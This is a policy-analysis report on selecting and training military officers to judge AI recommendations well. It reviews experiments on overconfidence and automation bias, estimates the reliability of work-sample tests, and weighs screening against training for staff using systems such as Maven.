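*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 93 freelancers on realistic tasks from their own occupations, which they completed with an AI agent in 386 sessions. A rating system adapted from online games separated each person's contribution from the agent's. People in the top quarter of the ratings beat the agent working alone 74% of the time, and those in the bottom quarter did so 27% of the time. The gap probably overstates lasting differences between people, because the ratings came from the same sessions, about four per person, and some people had lucky ones.

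People's self-reported familiarity with language models correlated with their rating at 0.30, but most of their attitudes to AI did not predict the rating. Shao and colleagues warn against using the ratings to screen individual workers.

Asking candidates whether they like advice from algorithms would be a poor substitute for watching them use it. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies in which people said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. These preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them, which depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

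### A work sample for AI-advised staff

A work sample would measure calibrated reliance directly. Each candidate would read short reports from an invented campaign and answer before and after seeing an AI system's recommendation, as participants did in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024).

The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the system made in exercises with known outcomes, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. An invented campaign would stop officers who have worked on a particular region from having an advantage, but it would also remove the local knowledge that might help them catch errors at work.

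Most experiments are too short to score individuals. Mishra and colleagues' used-car study gave each person 16 cases, about four of them with wrong advice, so one lucky guess could change a person's override rate by 25 percentage points. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) judged 50 cases. Swaroop and colleagues sorted people into halves using two probe questions, which would be far too few to rank officers.

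The next table shows the estimated reliability of longer tests in which a third of the recommendations are wrong. The estimates assume that officers override 50% of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between officers, and follow 85% of right advice. They also assume that officers' discrimination (d′) has a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Recommendations | Wrong ones | Reliability of the override rate | Reliability of discrimination |
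|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 240 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

On these assumptions, a test that affects careers needs at least 120 recommendations, 80 right and 40 wrong. At two minutes each, that takes four hours. Even then, Officer B, who is better than Officer A at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, would get the higher discrimination score only about 87 times in 100. With 30 recommendations, B would score higher about 71 times in 100.

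A test like this has to have a higher rate of wrong recommendations than the job does. If the system were right 95% of the time, candidates would have to judge 800 recommendations to see 40 wrong ones. But candidates who notice the higher error rate will become more suspicious of the system than they would be at work. The military should therefore select candidates for how well they tell right advice from wrong, and give less weight to how readily they accept advice, because officers can adjust that once they learn a system's record.

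Candidates may also rely on the AI less because an examiner is watching. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was right 85% of the time, and some workers were right more often than that with its help. When others could see how much workers relied on the AI, the number who were more accurate than it fell by a quarter. Examiners should tell candidates that they earn no credit simply for accepting or overriding advice.

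### When the AI model changes

A new model makes different mistakes, so the wrong recommendations in the old test no longer resemble those officers will see at work. It may also change when overriding the AI improves a decision. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. People with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was more accurate, but not when the people were. After an upgrade, a high scorer on the old test may therefore be too sceptical, as Officer B was with the stronger system.

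The agents that Shao and colleagues tested were current in early 2026, but newer ones had surpassed them by the end of the year. A work sample built around one model would probably need new recommendations at least once a year. Each new set would need a trial on officers whose careers did not depend on the results.

No one knows whether officers who discriminate well with one model also do so with the next. A military could find out by giving a few hundred officers both the old and the new version of the test. With 120 recommendations, each version has a reliability of 0.70, so the two sets of discrimination scores would correlate at about 0.70 at most, even if they measured the same ability. A correlation near 0.70 would mean that the old scores were still useful. A correlation of only 0.2 or 0.3 would mean that the skill depends mostly on the model, and selecting officers for it years in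 advance would achieve little.

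## Do the findings hold for military officers, and what would a staff allow?

The findings on overconfidence hold for military officers, but the findings on AI advice may hold only partly. Officers are about as overconfident as civilians, and a short briefing makes them more cautious. The few experiments that gave military or security personnel AI advice found more reluctance to follow it than blind trust in it. These experiments did not test whether actively open-minded thinking, cognitive reflection or numeracy predicts which officers use the advice well. A screening test would also be of limited use because there are often few eligible officers for each staff post.

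### Overconfidence among national security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries, 73% of them on active military duty. Each was attending one of four defence colleges, of the kind that officers who reach colonel normally attend. Each official judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

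When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Military and civilian officials did about equally badly, and so did a group of online workers who took one of the surveys. The officials' average Brier score was 0.280 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.250 by answering 50% every time.

Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who had not read this. Lower scores are better, and the improvement was a quarter of a standard deviation, 91% of which came from greater caution. Performance feedback had a similar effect on Stone and Opel's art students. Even after the briefing, the officials would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Friedman tested each person only once,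 so the effect may not have lasted.

These were quick, intuitive answers, and officials may be less overconfident in formal work. The intelligence forecasts in the analysis that Kelly and Mandel cite were underconfident.

Overconfidence can lead officers to reject good advice. Suppose an officer is 90% sure of the answer to a true/false question, and an AI system that is right 80% of the time disagrees. If officers who feel this sure really are right 90% of the time, the officer should keep their answer, because the AI will be right in only 31% of such disagreements. If they are right only 57% of the time, as in Friedman's data, the AI will be right in 75% of them. (Both figures assume that the officer and the AI make their mistakes independently.)

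Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement was in front of them. Friedman asked some people how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions like this they added up to 110%. Officers may therefore accept an AI's claim too easily when they have no view of their own, and reject it too easily when they do. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities at once. If an AI says a brigade will cross a river, an officer could ask how likely the brigade is to cross, stay put or withdraw.

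### Experiments with security professionals and cadets

In 2016, researchers gave the same advice to 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts about electric car sales, sanctions over a cyber attack and Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. They then saw advice, were told it came from either people or an algorithm, and could change their answers.

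The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the online workers' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. Three forecasts are too few to show that ignoring advice usually makes professionals less accurate, especially as the advice on sanctions was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened. In the same series of experiments, less numerate people had a weaker preference for algorithms. This is one of the few results on numeracy and algorithmic advice, but it concerns how readily people accept the advice, not how well they judge it.

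In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 members of the public in nine countries a task closer to military work. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, equally likely to be right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

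The chance that people changed an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they do not measure how well people told the two apart. Few people scored near the top of the scale, which makes the 16% less certain. If officers follow the same pattern and learning about AI causes it, a short introductory course could make complete beginners more likely to follow AI advice, whether right or wrong.

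*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and AI background.

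Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but other differences between the groups could also explain it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and most of the public sample lived outside the United States. Cadets also got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the public, so they may have paid more attention. Neither AI background nor trust in AI nor practice accuracy significantly predicted who followed wrong advice.

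The same paper reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials respectively. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they seem to count people as rejecting advice when they kept a first answer that the AI agreed with. The cadets would have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it can hardly have left out the cases of agreement.

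The published counts allow a rough correction. The cadets received right advice in about 258 trials and changed their answer in 29 of them. If 23% of their first answers were wrong, as during practice, they had about 59 wrong answers to correct and corrected about half. If time pressure raised the share of wrong first answers to 35%, they corrected about a third. On either assumption, they kept roughly nine in ten of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The cadets therefore seem to have done at least as well, on an easy visual task, as the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, who corrected 34% of their wrong answers when the advice was right and kept 80% of their right answers when it was wrong.

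Cadets also followed advice nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively. The public made no such distinction. Paying attention to test results is a good habit if the results are accurate, but in this experiment the tested adviser was no more likely to be right.

### Serving personnel and strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of serving personnel, ran two experiments on air strikes with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close copy of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence that participants were reluctant to rely on the AI, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

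Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who ran the study with two colleagues, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference disappeared when participants saw more detailed information.

Participants in the experiment did not over-rely on AI in the sense of preferring a machine to a person, but the published summaries do not show whether they could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The result also conflicts with the behaviour of the cadets, who followed AI and human advice about equally often. People may be more cautious about AI when a strike could kill civilians than when they are recognising aircraft in an exercise.

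Senior American officers' stated trust in AI also depends on the stakes. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in invented military AI systems for *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones. It was 0.31 lower when a system's use led to the most civilian deaths instead of the fewest. Officers were partly judging whether they approved of the outcome rather than whether the system's next recommendation would be right. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But Lushenko did not give the officers any advice to accept or reject, so their answers may not match what they would do.

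### Rank, time pressure and accountability

Rank does not protect officers from overconfidence, since the officials in Friedman's study were overconfident and most were well into their careers. Rank may have more effect on how officers respond to an AI's mistake. A captain who thinks the system is wrong may hesitate to say so if the general has already seen its output and liked it. Kahn and colleagues write that standing orders can also direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the headquarters is at fault, and screening or training individual officers would not correct the problem.

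Military crews have relied on automated systems both too little and too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, faulty automatic identification by American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the usual practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings.

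Time pressure probably makes people rely more on advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which combined short time limits with more of the aircraft hidden. But they had at most ten seconds, while an officer planning next month's supply convoys has days and could check an AI's figures against another source.

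Accountability could make officers more or less likely to follow AI advice, depending on what the AI recommends. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. An officer who fears blame may therefore reject a recommendation to strike. If the AI instead warns that an enemy brigade is about to attack, rejecting the advice is still the less active choice, but the officer could face severe blame for a surprise attack. The Israeli results may not carry over to staff work involving such warnings.

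### Where staffs use AI advice in late 2026

AI advice is now common in American headquarters. The main source is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that it had replaced between six and ten older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

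Targeting staff have felt the biggest change. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

AI has also reached more routine staff jobs. The Marines have an AI tool for writing operational reports (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). At US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies, technical experts worked alongside operators during the Iran war and built dozens of trial apps, according to Vincent (2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

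Adoption is uneven, however. Canter (2026) argues in *Automating the Action Officer* that Pentagon "action officers", the staff who prepare papers and briefings and coordinate between offices, still do much the same work as their predecessors in 1956. Canter, a former action officer, wants to automate much of this work but warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking.

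There are too many users to screen everyone practically. A four-hour work sample, about the minimum for a reliable individual score, would take 100,000 people 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. A two-minute briefing like Friedman's would take them about 3,300 hours. A military could reasonably give the long test only for a few posts, such as those where one officer's mistake could lead to an attack on the wrong target.

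### How officers reach a staff post

A headquarters cannot choose from the whole officer corps. The job may require a major from the intelligence branch with the right security clearance, a staff college education and perhaps a foreign language. The officer must also be due for a move, which in the US Army usually happens every two or three years.

These requirements shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose a branch has 600 majors, a third of them are due to move this year, and half of those have the right schooling and clearance. That leaves 100 eligible officers. If the branch has 80 such posts to fill, it can turn away only 20. With a test validity of 0.2, picking the 80 highest scorers would raise average performance by only 0.07 standard deviations, about a third of what a modest course might add.

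Screening looks better if only a few of the posts depend heavily on AI advice. If ten do, the branch could give them to the ten highest scorers out of 100 and gain about 0.35 standard deviations in those posts. The other 70 posts would then get slightly weaker officers, which matters little if those posts involve no AI advice. But some of the top ten will have the wrong specialism or be needed elsewhere, so the gain would be smaller.

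Since 2019 the US Army has used an online assignment market, in which officers rank the posts they want and units rank the officers they want. Units could consider a score for handling AI advice alongside other information, without setting a pass mark that would exclude low scorers. However, popular headquarters would probably attract most of the high scorers, leaving fewer for the others.

### What armed forces already test

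Militaries test general ability much more than judgment about advice. Applicants to the American enlisted ranks take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which covers arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary, reading and technical subjects. Many officers never take it. West Point uses college admission tests, but the Army's Officer Candidate School requires a minimum score on part of the ASVAB. The Air Force has its own Officer Qualifying Test (AFOQT), with verbal and mathematical sections.

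These tests overlap with the CRT and numeracy tests, though the scores may be ten or fifteen years old by the time an officer becomes a major.

The Army also gives enlisted applicants a personality test, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), which uses forced-choice questions to make faking harder. A similar format could suit an AOT scale, but its developers would have to show that the scale predicts how officers use AI advice.

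The US Army's Command Assessment Program is the closest model for a thorough assessment of officers. In early 2020 the Army brought about 750 candidates for battalion command to Fort Knox, Kentucky, for several days. They took cognitive and fitness tests, wrote an essay and met a psychologist. A panel then interviewed each of them from behind a curtain, to reduce bias. The Army also collected ratings from the candidates' peers and subordinates.

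This shows that an army can assess hundreds of mid-career officers in person, under supervision, when it thinks a post is important enough. A four-hour exercise with AI advice would have fitted into the programme. But the Army was choosing commanders, and a similar effort for every staff post would take far more travel and working time.

The Army has also begun to select officers to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, through a specialty for AI and machine learning officers (49B) that it announced in December 2025. These officers need technical skill, but that skill would not necessarily make them the best judges of whether an enemy brigade will cross a river.

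Official policy on AI users has focused on training. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train the people who use AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias (over-reliance on machines). As Kahn and colleagues quote it, the provision calls for sufficient understanding but includes no test of whether people can spot a system's errors.

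### What officers are likely to accept

Officers seem willing to have their judgment tested when the results are for their own use. In most groups, more than 90% took part in Friedman's study. The colleges had agreed to run the surveys in exchange for individual feedback, and officials in every group said this kind of feedback was new to them. Several schools have since made the training part of their core courses, according to ScienceBlog.

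They might react differently if the scores affected their careers. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on the accuracy of their judgments because the data could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

Records from daily work raise the same difficulty. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that units appoint an officer to document AI flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. These records would make good training material because they would show where a particular system fails. But if they counted against officers competing for posts, those officers would have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the unit would lose the information. A headquarters that wants both error reports and a selection test would need to keep them separate.

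### Scarce experts and unscreened commanders

A pass mark could exclude the people most likely to notice that an AI system is wrong. Suppose an officer who knows the enemy's army well scores two standard deviations below another candidate on a screening test with a validity of 0.2. The test predicts that the expert will perform 0.4 standard deviations worse. If knowledge of the enemy improves performance by 0.5 standard deviations, the headquarters should still choose the expert. For comparison, the art history lecture improved beginners' discrimination by about twice that much.

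Supporters of screening can reply that experts don't always use advice well. The national security professionals in the 2016 experiment knew more about the subject than the online workers, but their final forecasts were less accurate when an algorithm advised them. An expert who dismisses every AI assessment gets no benefit from a good system. This is a much stronger reason to test experts in their own field, on the advice they will receive, than to reject them for a low score on general puzzles.

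Screening only the staff also leaves out the commander, who makes the decision. If a commander sees the AI's assessment directly, as Maven now makes possible, a careful staff officer may have no chance to correct it first. A commander who distrusts AI can also overrule an officer who was right to accept its advice. Commanders are few and their mistakes have serious consequences, so the argument for screening is stronger for them than for most of their staff. But they also have the most power to refuse a test, and any army that introduced one would have to decide whether to deny command to an otherwise excellent officer who scored poorly.

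### What a training certificate can hide

Training avoids these problems because it excludes nobody, but a certificate of attendance is weak evidence of skill. Suppose officers override 50% of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a course raises everyone's rate by 10 points. The share of officers who override less than 40% of wrong advice then falls from about 25% to about 9%. If the course requires only attendance, that remaining 9% receive the same certificate as everyone else.

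Attendance records from the doctors' 20-hour AI course would not have shown which doctors were most likely to be misled by ChatGPT's errors. A certificate could even do harm if it leads a commander to check the holder's work less.

Defenders of training for everyone can answer that a weak officer who has improved is better than one who never took the course, and that someone has to fill the post. This argument is strong when a branch has 100 eligible majors for 80 jobs, but weaker for the few posts where the headquarters has a real choice of people or could have a second officer check the first one's decisions.
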